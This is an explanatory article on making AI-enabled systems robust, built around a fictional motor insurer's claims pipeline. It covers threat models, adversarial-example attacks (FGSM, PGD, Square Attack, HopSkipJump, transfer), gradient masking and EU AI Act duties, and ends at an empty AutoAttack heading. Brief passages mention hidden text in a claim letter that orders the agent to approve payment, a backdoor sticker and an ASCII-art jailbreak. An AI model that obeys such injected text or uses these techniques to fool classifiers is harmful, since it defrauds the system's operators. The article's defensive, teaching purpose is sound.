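# Making AI-enabled information systems robust to attacks, bad data and uncertainty

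## Robustness and resilience in a system that contains a learned model

An AI-enabled system is a software system in which at least one component, the model, learned its behaviour from data instead of being explicitly programmed. The system also includes databases, documents, hardware and usually some people who review the model's output. A disturbance is anything that pushes the system away from normal working, and robustness is the system's ability to keep behaving acceptably during a stated disturbance. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness in nearly the same way. Resilience also includes the ability to detect a disturbance, degrade in a controlled way, recover and adapt.

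Research on robustness and resilience is spread across several fields. Security researchers study attacks, statisticians study changing data, and hardware engineers study memory errors. Most published work therefore deals with one kind of disturbance at a time, as Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) found in their review, *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*. Writers on resilience also differ widely in what they mean by the word.

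### How a model learns to score a photo

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might sort photos of damaged cars into "minor damage" and "severe damage". The computer represents each photo as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier is a very long formula that turns this list into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that severe damage is more likely. The formula often contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These typically start at random values, so the scores are worthless at first.

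Training finds better parameter values. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, explain the procedure with readings from a particle detector, and the same procedure works for photos. A damage assessor has labelled the bumper photo as severe, stored as a 1. Suppose the classifier currently gives it 0.3. The loss measures how wrong that score is, for instance as the squared difference: (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. Suppose the score rises by half as much as one particular parameter does. The gradient for that parameter is then −0.7, so increasing it lowers the loss. Training raises the parameter by a small multiple of the gradient's size. With a multiple of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.07, the score goes from 0.3 to about 0.335, and the loss falls to about 0.44.

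In practice the computer adjusts all parameters at once and uses the average loss over many photos. In symbols, each step is

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \phi_{\text{old}} - \lambda \nabla R(\phi_{\text{old}})$$

where φ stands for the parameters, R for the average loss on the training photos, ∇R for its gradient and λ for the small multiple, called the learning rate. The computer repeats the step until the loss stops falling usefully. The developers then run the classifier on test photos that played no part in training. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy. They also choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which a score counts as "severe". A lower threshold catches more of the severe cases and raises more false alarms.

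A language model goes through the same kind of training, but learns to predict the next piece of a text. It produces answers by repeating that prediction, and further training makes it follow instructions. Two additions, retrieval and an agent program, make it a working part of a business. Retrieval finds stored documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's input, so the operator can change what the model works from without retraining it. An agent is a program in which the model's output selects an action, such as a database query or a payment order. Ordinary code carries out the action and puts the result back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

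The instructions and documents that the model receives in this way arrive as one stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separation between the two. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

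### The claims system

A hypothetical motor insurer has automated its small claims. A classifier scores the damage photos. A language-model agent reads the claim letter, retrieves the customer's policy documents and can approve payments of up to 500 euros. People review all other claims, including every claim that the agent would refuse. This section calls the whole arrangement the claims system.

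The insurer is fictional but realistic. At Allianz, fully automated processing handled 49.7% of German pet insurance claims in 2025, and uncertain cases went to staff, according to *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The company is more cautious in Australia, where seven AI agents check claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how the agents verify the cover and the weather and look for signs of fraud in under five minutes, after which a person decides on the payment.

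In an example claim, Marta finds a scrape along the door of her parked car and uploads a photo and a letter asking for 420 euros. The classifier scores the photo 0.12, well under the threshold, so the damage counts as minor. The agent takes the date, number plate and amount from the letter, searches the document store for her policy and finds the clause on parked vehicles. The clause covers the damage and the sum is under the limit, so the agent calls the payment tool and Marta gets her money that afternoon. If the score had been high or the clause unclear, the claim would have gone to a reviewer. The insurer later uses the reviewers' decisions as labels to retrain the classifier.

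### Attacks, changed conditions and faults

Moskalenko and colleagues sort disturbances into adversarial attacks, drift and faults. An attack is deliberate. Drift means that the data in use now differ from the model's training data, whether because the inputs look different, the mix of cases has changed or the right answer has changed. A fault is a defect or malfunction in hardware or software, and it may lie dormant for a long time before it causes an error. All three can affect Marta's claim at nearly every step.

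| Where it enters | Attack | Changed conditions | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo upload | The claimant alters or fabricates the photo | Night shots, new cameras, hail dents absent from the training photos | The upload cuts the file short |
| Training data | Someone slips in mislabelled photos | Repair prices rise and old "minor" labels go stale | A database migration swaps labels |
| Stored parameters | An attacker flips chosen bits in memory | | A voltage dip flips a random bit |
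| Claim letter | Hidden text orders the agent to approve | Letters arrive in a new language | The scanner garbles the amount |
| Document store | Someone plants a false policy clause | New terms apply but the old version is still on file | The search returns another customer's policy |
| Payment tool | An intruder forges the tool's reply | The bank changes its data format | A timeout leads to a double payment |
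| Human review | A flood of dummy claims swamps the staff | A storm multiplies the genuine ones | The queue software drops cases |

The first row already has real examples. The British insurer Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, worth £233 million, and reported a growing number backed by AI-generated images and manipulated documents, according to LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*. An analysis by the insurer Zurich found that about one in five fake claims used AI-made evidence, as reported in TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. Both figures cover only fraud that the companies caught, so they don't measure how much went undetected. They also cover more than attacks that fool a classifier. If a fraudster generates a picture of a wrecked car, a classifier that scores the damage as "severe" has read the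 picture correctly, so improving its damage scoring would not expose the fake accident.

The three columns describe where a disturbance comes from, which can be hard to tell from the symptoms. Bits in memory flip by accident, but an attacker can also flip them on purpose by reading neighbouring memory cells very fast, a technique called Rowhammer. Someone who feeds false examples to a model that keeps learning can make them look like a genuine change in the world. Moskalenko and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing drift detectors could not distinguish such an attack from a real change. Retraining on the latest claims is sensible when new car models have appeared, but it is a serious mistake if the data was planted.

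### Robustness is one stage of resilience

Moskalenko and colleagues separate robustness from resilience using four stages from a 2012 report on natural disasters by the US National Academy of Sciences. A hailstorm shows how these stages apply to the claims system.

Planning happens before the storm, when the insurer works out what could go wrong, installs detectors, removes known weaknesses and backs up the model and its data. Absorbing starts with the first hail photos, which show small round dents that were rare in training. If the classifier still scores them acceptably, it is robust to this disturbance and little else needs to be done. If not, the system can step down through reduced modes that the insurer set up in advance. It might lower the agent's limit to 100 euros, then send all hail claims to reviewers, then only register claims and confirm receipt. Engineers call this controlled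 or graceful degradation. Recovering means returning to normal speed and accuracy, perhaps with a classifier retrained on labelled hail photos. Adapting means changing the system so that the next storm does less damage, for instance by adding a permanent category for hail.

Robustness concerns the stage in which a system absorbs a disturbance, and a system that is strong at that stage can still be weak afterwards. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two properties separately in more than 82,000 experiments on groups of learned controllers for robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power-grid voltage. They measured robustness by recording performance under a continuing disturbance, and resilience by starting the controllers from an already disturbed state, removing the disturbance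 and recording how well they did from there. Some controllers coped with constant noise but could not recover from an unusual starting state, while others did the reverse. Under mild disturbances, tuning for ordinary performance tended to improve both properties, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew.

Li and colleagues use "resilience" for recovery alone, which is narrower than the four stages, and their experiments involve an insurer's paperwork, which is very different from a drone swarm. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a robustness score cannot replace a measurement of recovery. Resilience also differs from the older engineering ideas of reliability, which aims to make failure unlikely, and fault tolerance, which handles failures that the designers foresaw. In *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), resilience extends to conditions that nobody specified in advance.

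### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even without any disturbance, some of the classifier's answers deserve more trust than others. Suppose two doors have identical dents, but the frame behind one of them is bent. The repair bills will differ even though the photos look the same, and more photos would not help because the bent frame does not show in them. This uncertainty lies in the outcome itself and is called aleatoric. If a photo instead shows an electric van and the training set contained none, the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and is called epistemic.

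The border depends on what the model can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's exact motion could predict it better than chance. Likewise, if an insurer adds a frame measurement to each photo, a model can learn to solve the puzzle of the identical dents.

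Epistemic uncertainty, which textbooks usually describe as the part that more data would remove, can be removed only by the right data, as Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the claims system's version of the proof, a blow to the underside of a certain electric van either always ruins the battery or never does, and the insurer does not know which. Its records cover only petrol cars, whose repairs have no bearing on the question. Whether it has ten such records or ten million, the two answers remain equally likely, but opening up one van after such a blow would settle the question. In a noisier version of the problem, a single van is not enough, but each further one still shrinks the uncertainty by a roughly constant factor.

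Young also analyzed missing cases that do appear in the normal flow of data, but rarely. If vans make up one claim in ten thousand, the insurer learns almost nothing about them until it has collected on the order of ten thousand claims, so it would do better to inspect some vans. Moskalenko and colleagues classify inputs completely outside the training data as a case of aleatoric uncertainty, though usage is unsettled. By Young's argument, that label is misleading whenever a few examples from the new region would resolve the uncertainty.

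### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

The rule "no automatic payment above 500 euros" is a line of code. A tester can read it, try 499, 500 and 501, and be fairly confident about every other amount. The classifier cannot be checked this way because no line of its code defines a dent, and the labelled photos are the closest thing it has to a specification. Reading its parameters does not help much either. According to Moskalenko and colleagues, one of the basic weaknesses of neural networks, the layered formulas behind most current models, is that an attack shows up in wrong behaviour but cannot be found by inspecting the code or parameters.

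That leaves testing by example, which covers very few of the possible inputs. Even a small photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If the classifier gets 9,800 of 10,000 test photos right, its clean accuracy of 98% is a fair forecast for new photos of the same sort that arrive at random. But an attacker needs only one photo that fails, and can search for it. Someone may also have planted a backdoor during training, so that the classifier scores any car with a certain sticker on its bumper as severely damaged. If no test photo shows the sticker, the backdoor won't lower the measured accuracy.

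Tests under disturbance help, but Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to another. A classifier that copes with grainy photos may still fail on blurred ones. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that some of their controllers tolerated noise in every controller's actions but failed when noise affected what a single controller observed. Failures can also arise between components that each pass their own tests. For example, the classifier may score Marta's door correctly and the agent may correctly apply the clause it was given, but the payment is wrong because the search returned last year's policy.

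For these reasons, Owotogbe and colleagues ask that any claim of robustness name the thing under test, the behaviour that counts as acceptable and the conditions under which it must hold. For example, "the classifier is robust" is too vague, but someone can check the claim that it correctly classifies at least 95% of the test photos when noise of a stated strength covers them. If the disturbance is an attack, the conditions must include a threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

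## Stating what the system must withstand

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness claim must specify robustness "of what" and "to what", and that the answers depend on the use, the data and the model. A testable claim specifies what is being tested, the behaviour it must keep, the disturbance it must withstand, a metric that turns the results into a number, and an acceptance criterion that the number must meet. The two examples below are for the claims system and use invented numbers.

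| Part | Photo classifier | Whole claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Under test | Version 3, with the threshold at 0.5 | Classifier, agent, document store, payment tool and reviewers |
| Behaviour to keep | Photos of severe damage score above the threshold | The agent pays only what the customer's current policy covers |
| Disturbance | An attacker who knows the parameters changes each number in a photo by at most 4 | A hailstorm triples the number of claims for a week |
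| Metric | Share of 2,000 severe test photos still scored correctly under a named attack | Share of automatic payments that a later check finds wrong |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% | At most 1% |

The claim about the classifier covers only severe damage because a low score helps an insurance claim through without human review. Someone who submits a photo of a wreck from a scrapyard gains if the classifier scores the damage as minor. Scoring minor damage as severe sends an honest customer to a reviewer, which takes time but rarely costs money. A single accuracy figure for all photos would not distinguish between these two errors.

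The metric in that column is robust accuracy. Suppose the classifier gets 1,940 of the 2,000 photos right before the attack, and the attack makes it get 140 of those wrong. It still gets 1,800 right, so its robust accuracy is 90% and it just passes. If the testers count only the photos that the classifier had right at the start, the attack success rate is 140 out of 1,940, or about 7%. Both figures describe the same test, so testers need to state which photos they counted.

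The insurer has to base the 90% on its view of the consequences. Ordinary code caps each automatic payment at 500 euros, so if fraudsters submit 100 altered photos and 10 get through, the loss is at most 5,000 euros. But this assumes that the fraudsters don't know which photos will work. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test photos on it first and upload only those that work. A limit on payments per customer may then protect the insurer better than a few more points of robust accuracy. Owotogbe and colleagues mention two other possible criteria, a maximum change in the output (such as "the score moves by no more than 0.1") and a maximum probability of error. They also want the scope of a robustness claim to include its justified exclusions, so the insurer should write down that its claim about the classifier does not cover AI-generated photos.

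### The threat model

The insurer can write its threat model using the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which describes attacks by the stage at which they take place and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack on integrity makes the system produce a wrong output that suits the attacker, such as a low score for a wrecked car. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system promptly, for example by submitting inputs that take unusually long to process. An attack on confidentiality, which the taxonomy calls "privacy", extracts information such as training photos or another customer's policy. For generative models, the taxonomy also includes misuse, where someone bypasses a developer's restrictions on harmful uses, for example by getting the insurer's agent to write a fake repair invoice.

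Attacks can take place during training or after deployment. The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities: control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the deployed model and the source code; the ability to submit queries; and a "label limit". The label limit is a restriction, under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. Dishonest claimants face this restriction because their photos may end up in the next training set, but the insurer's reviewers supply the labels.

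An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white box to black box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and any defences. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as the model's design but not its parameters. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see results, but knows little or nothing else. An ordinary claimant is close to the black-box end and sees only whether the money arrives the same afternoon. That may still be enough, because recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A thousand claims from one customer would attract attention, but an attacker could make a thousand attempts unnoticed if the insurer offered an app that showed the damage score instantly. Keeping the classifier secret is only a partial defence, because alterations computed on one model often fool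 another.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system in the worst case. If a system fails a white-box test, that therefore does not prove that ordinary claimants can do the same damage.

For the claims system, one threat model might read: "A dishonest claimant wants an automatic payment, acts after deployment, sees only whether the insurer pays at once, and can alter the photo and the letter but not the parameters, the labels or the payment tool." The insurer needs a separate threat model for a former employee who has a copy of the classifier. The taxonomy does not cover conventional break-ins, which other security guides address, so the insurer must use conventional security analysis for an intruder who forges the payment tool's replies.

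### Measuring the size of a change

The phrase "at most 4" in the table is a perturbation budget. Suppose a tiny image consists of the three numbers (100, 150, 200), and an attacker changes it to (103, 150, 196). The perturbation δ is the difference, (3, 0, −4). Researchers commonly measure its size in one of three ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| = 4$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} = \sqrt{3^2 + 0^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

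$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{how many } \delta_i \text{ differ from } 0 = 2$$

The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the ℓ0 size is how many numbers changed. A budget ε limits one of these sizes. The example is within an ℓ∞ budget of 4 but exceeds a budget of 3. Papers often rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 4 becomes 4/255.

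The three measures permit very different changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 allows (104, 154, 204), where every number has changed by 4. An ℓ0 budget of 1 rules that out but allows (255, 150, 200), where one number has changed by 155. The contrast grows with the size of the image. If an attacker changes all 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 photo by 4, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1,552. An ℓ2 budget of that size would also allow the attacker to change 37 numbers from 0 to 255, which turns about a dozen pixels from black to white and leaves the rest of the photo untouched.

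Budgets are popular because they are exact enough for tests and proofs. A small budget also makes it reasonable to assume that the right answer hasn't changed, since a dent still looks like a dent after every pixel value has changed by 4. But many changes that people consider harmless fall far outside any small budget. If a row of pixels (0, 255, 0) shifts by one place, it becomes (0, 0, 255), and the ℓ∞ size of that change is 255, the largest possible. Rotating a photo slightly has a similar effect along every sharp edge.

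Text has no obvious counterpart to these distances. Adding "not" to a policy clause reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered the same request when the attacker drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. A sticker changes a small area a lot, and it has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. A useful budget for stickers on cars would therefore specify their size, position and the range of camera angles.

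Real attackers may ignore small budgets. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of computing optimal changes. The sample leaves out pages that the detector confidently misjudged, so it may under-represent more sophisticated attacks. Still, an insurer has good reason to state in its robustness claims how much cropping and blurring its system can withstand, alongside any ℓ∞ budget.

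### Why evidence does not carry over

Random noise and an attack can change each number by the same amount and have very different effects. A simplified classifier might compute its score as a weighted sum of the photo's 150,528 numbers, where all weights have the same size *w* but some are positive and some negative. If every number moves up or down by 4 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 4*w* × √150,528, or 1,552*w*. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every number by 4 in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by 4*w* × 150,528, or about 602,000*w*. That is 388 times the typical shift from noise. Neural networks often behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are small, so a classifier can withstand large random noise and still fail against an attack that makes much smaller changes.

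Withstanding an attack that changes each number by at most 4 also doesn't show that a system can withstand blur, fog or darkness, which change many numbers by far more.

The reliability of the whole system depends heavily on whether its components fail on the same claims. Suppose that during a storm the classifier, the document search and the agent's reading of the policy each succeed on 95% of claims. All three succeed on 95% of claims if their errors fall on the same ones, but on only 85% if the errors fall on entirely different ones. Only a test of the whole system can show which figure is closer to the truth. Attackers can also target several components at once. Some studies found that models which combine images and text resist certain attacks better, but Vassilev and colleagues cite others in which attackers succeeded by altering both together.

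Conversely, a system can be more robust than its model. The payment cap holds however badly the classifier errs, as long as the code that enforces the cap works. An insurer that cannot make its classifier withstand an attack may still be able to support a claim about the most money it could lose.

### What practitioners want from an audit

An audit checks whether the evidence for a robustness claim is good enough. In 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues investigated what such audits should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. They then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience, found on GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. They kept 128 of the 143 responses.

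Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement or strong agreement. The researchers counted a requirement as strongly supported if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it, and 41 of the 43 requirements met both criteria. After the survey, comments from two respondents led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, which no respondent rated. Under it, auditors should identify the external models, data and services on which a system depends, and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. This matters to an insurer that rents its language model from another company.

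The list is a useful checklist, but the survey shows only what people in the field consider sensible. The researchers chose whom to invite, and about 8% responded, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. Respondents could also approve every requirement without having to weigh its cost against the others. The researchers revised some of the wording afterwards, so the ratings do not always apply to the final text. Most importantly, nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more failures than audits that don't. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated how well it works in real audits.

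### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

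Article 15 of the EU AI Act places errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to bridge such gaps between legal and technical vocabularies. Article 15 contains no budget, metric or pass mark, but Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

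As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, set the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. The same article lists the insurance uses under Annex III as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A motor insurer's claims system is therefore probably not high-risk, though the insurer can still use Article 15 as a checklist.

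Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 15's general terms into requirements an engineer can check. The first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Providers who follow it are legally presumed to comply with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026). That presumption does not cover Article 15.

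The standards for Article 15 are less advanced. DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the starting date for the robustness standard in its *AI trustworthiness framework* project. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), reached the draft-for-comment stage in May 2026. *Lost in Vagueness* warned in 2025 that the planned standards aimed to cover all sectors and did not yet offer the range of technical options providers need.

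Until the European standards arrive, providers can use voluntary guidance, including a robustness guide that AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, issued for this period. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks among the published standards. Another part of that series, on statistical methods, is in draft.

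## Testing a model against deliberately altered inputs

To test a classifier against an attack, testers search for the most harmful change that the perturbation budget allows. For a photo x with the correct label y, they look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\phi,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where δ is the change, ε the budget, φ the classifier's parameters and L the loss on this one photo. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this formula to describe attacks and defences in the same terms. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the photo to make the loss large. If the classifier gets x + δ wrong, the search has found an adversarial example.

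### One step along the gradient

The quickest search uses a gradient, as training does, but calculates it for the numbers in the photo instead of the parameters. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\phi, x, y)\right)$$

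This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation per photo.

The weighted-sum classifier from the previous section, called a linear classifier, shows why this attack works. This time the photo is greyscale and has 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The weighted sum is a raw score z, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a final score between 0 and 1. Suppose a photo of severe damage has a raw score of 1.5 and a final score of 0.82. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and so lowers every number with a positive weight by that amount and raises every number with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the raw score by only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3.0. The raw score is now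 −1.5 and the final score 0.18, so the classifier rates the damage as minor.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the raw score by √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, which leaves the final score at about 0.82. The gap widens as photos get larger. For a photo made up of a million numbers, with weights of the same size, the aligned change would move the raw score by 300 and the noise by about 0.3.

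Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear classifiers. They tested their attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It raised a linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change, but people could still read the digits.

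Linearity is only part of the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output from an image to its adversarial counterpart and found that the output's slope changed more often in that direction than in random directions. A single straight step can therefore miss the most damaging input within the perturbation budget.

### Many smaller steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

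$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\phi, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any number outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Suppose one number in the photo starts at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. Three steps upward take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back at 0.53. If the gradient has changed sign by the fourth step, the number moves down to 0.52 instead. The search can get stuck, so testers usually run it from several random starting points within the budget.

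Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much worse changes, but acknowledged that the searches might have missed a few isolated, far more harmful ones.

True worst-case accuracy is the share of photos for which no permitted change would cause an error. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. No known method can therefore do it efficiently in every case. Testers run attacks instead and count a photo as correct if the attacks fail on it. A better attack might have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, and only a proof can supply a lower bound.

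In the insurer's invented test, the classifier got 1,800 of 2,000 severe photos right under attack, just meeting the 90% criterion. Suppose a second attack fools it on 130 photos, fewer than the first attack did, but 60 of these are photos it got right under the first attack. The classifier then withstands both attacks on 1,740 photos, or 87%, and fails the test.

### Testing with scores or decisions alone

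Some attacks do not need the model's gradient. If the insurer's app displayed the damage score, an attacker could make random changes to the image and keep each one only if it lowered the score. Square Attack is a score-based test that works this way, altering randomly placed square patches.

A decision-based test uses only the model's final answer, such as "paid at once" or "sent to a reviewer". HopSkipJump, for example, starts with a picture that already gets the answer the attacker wants, say a photo of a light scratch, and blends it towards the photo of the wreck until the answer is about to flip. It then tries small random changes around that point to find which direction leads back to the wanted answer. Repeating these steps makes the picture look more and more like the wreck while the model still classes it as minor damage.

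These searches can require many queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tested Square Attack and HopSkipJump on a defended malware detector. Square Attack succeeded in 24.3% of attempts, with an average of 2,847 queries, and HopSkipJump succeeded in 18.7%, with an average of 1,923.

An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it without querying the real model, and then submit them to the real one. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this transfer to the similarity of models trained for the same task. If two models have learned similar weights, a change to the input that fools one is likely to fool the other. They tested this by computing adversarial examples on a neural network and giving them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they picked the same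 wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the network and a much less linear model. The researchers noted that their explanation did not cover all the shared mistakes.

Transfer is a weaker test than a direct attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, a network hardened by Mądry and colleagues classified more than 64% of altered images correctly under transfer attacks, but only 46% under the strongest white-box attack. How well an attack transfers also depends on the substitute network. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on ordinary networks transferred well to both ordinary and hardened networks, while those computed on hardened networks transferred poorly to ordinary ones.

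### When the gradient is useless

A gradient-based attack can also fail because the gradient it receives is wrong or zero. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the model look robust even though harmful changes exist within the budget.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes how rounding left an attack without a usable gradient. The attack targeted classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. For one image, a network gave "marked" a raw score of about 49.2 and "blank" about −48.6. The network converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probability of "blank" was so small that the computer rounded it to 0 and the probability of "marked" to 1. The attack used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given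 to the right answer. Its gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which here was 1 − 1 = 0, so the attack had no direction in which to alter the image.

Under this attack, the network's robust accuracy rose from 16.8% with a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% with 16/255. It was still 64.4% with 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. These results cannot reflect real robustness, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. When the researchers attacked the difference between the raw scores instead, robust accuracy was 0% at every budget. The network had no built-in defence, and its developers had not tried to hide anything. The insurer's classifier also chooses between two categories, so its testers should check for the same problem.

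Many earlier cases of masked gradients came from defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, while keeping their changes to the inputs within the limits the developers had set.

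The attackers found three causes of unreliable gradients and a way around each. Some defences included a step such as rounding every pixel value. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The attackers kept the rounding when they calculated the classifier's answer but ignored it when they calculated the gradient, which works because a rounded photo is close to the original. Other defences altered each photo at random, for instance by resizing it, so the gradient from a single run could mislead. The attackers averaged the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. A third group of defences cleaned the photo through a long chain of calculations in which the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. For these, the attackers searched only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

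Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms that testers can look for.

| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has more information |
| Some photos survive an attack with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the entire photo |
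| Random changes succeed where a gradient-based attack fails | A useful gradient should make the search easier |
| A larger budget does not increase the attack's success | It permits every change that the smaller budget does |

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these symptoms as proof that a defence was sound, although the original paper had warned that the list might be incomplete. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five symptoms. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

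A more direct check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image, and the results were about the same. The defence's real gradient had evidently given the attack little useful information. Testers can also attack a copy of the model that omits the step interfering with the gradient. For example, developers often round a model's numbers so that it runs on a phone, and this rounding makes many gradients zero. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), attackers compute the attack on an unrounded copy instead, and such attacks often work better on rounded models than on unrounded ones.

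### AutoAttack and RobustBench

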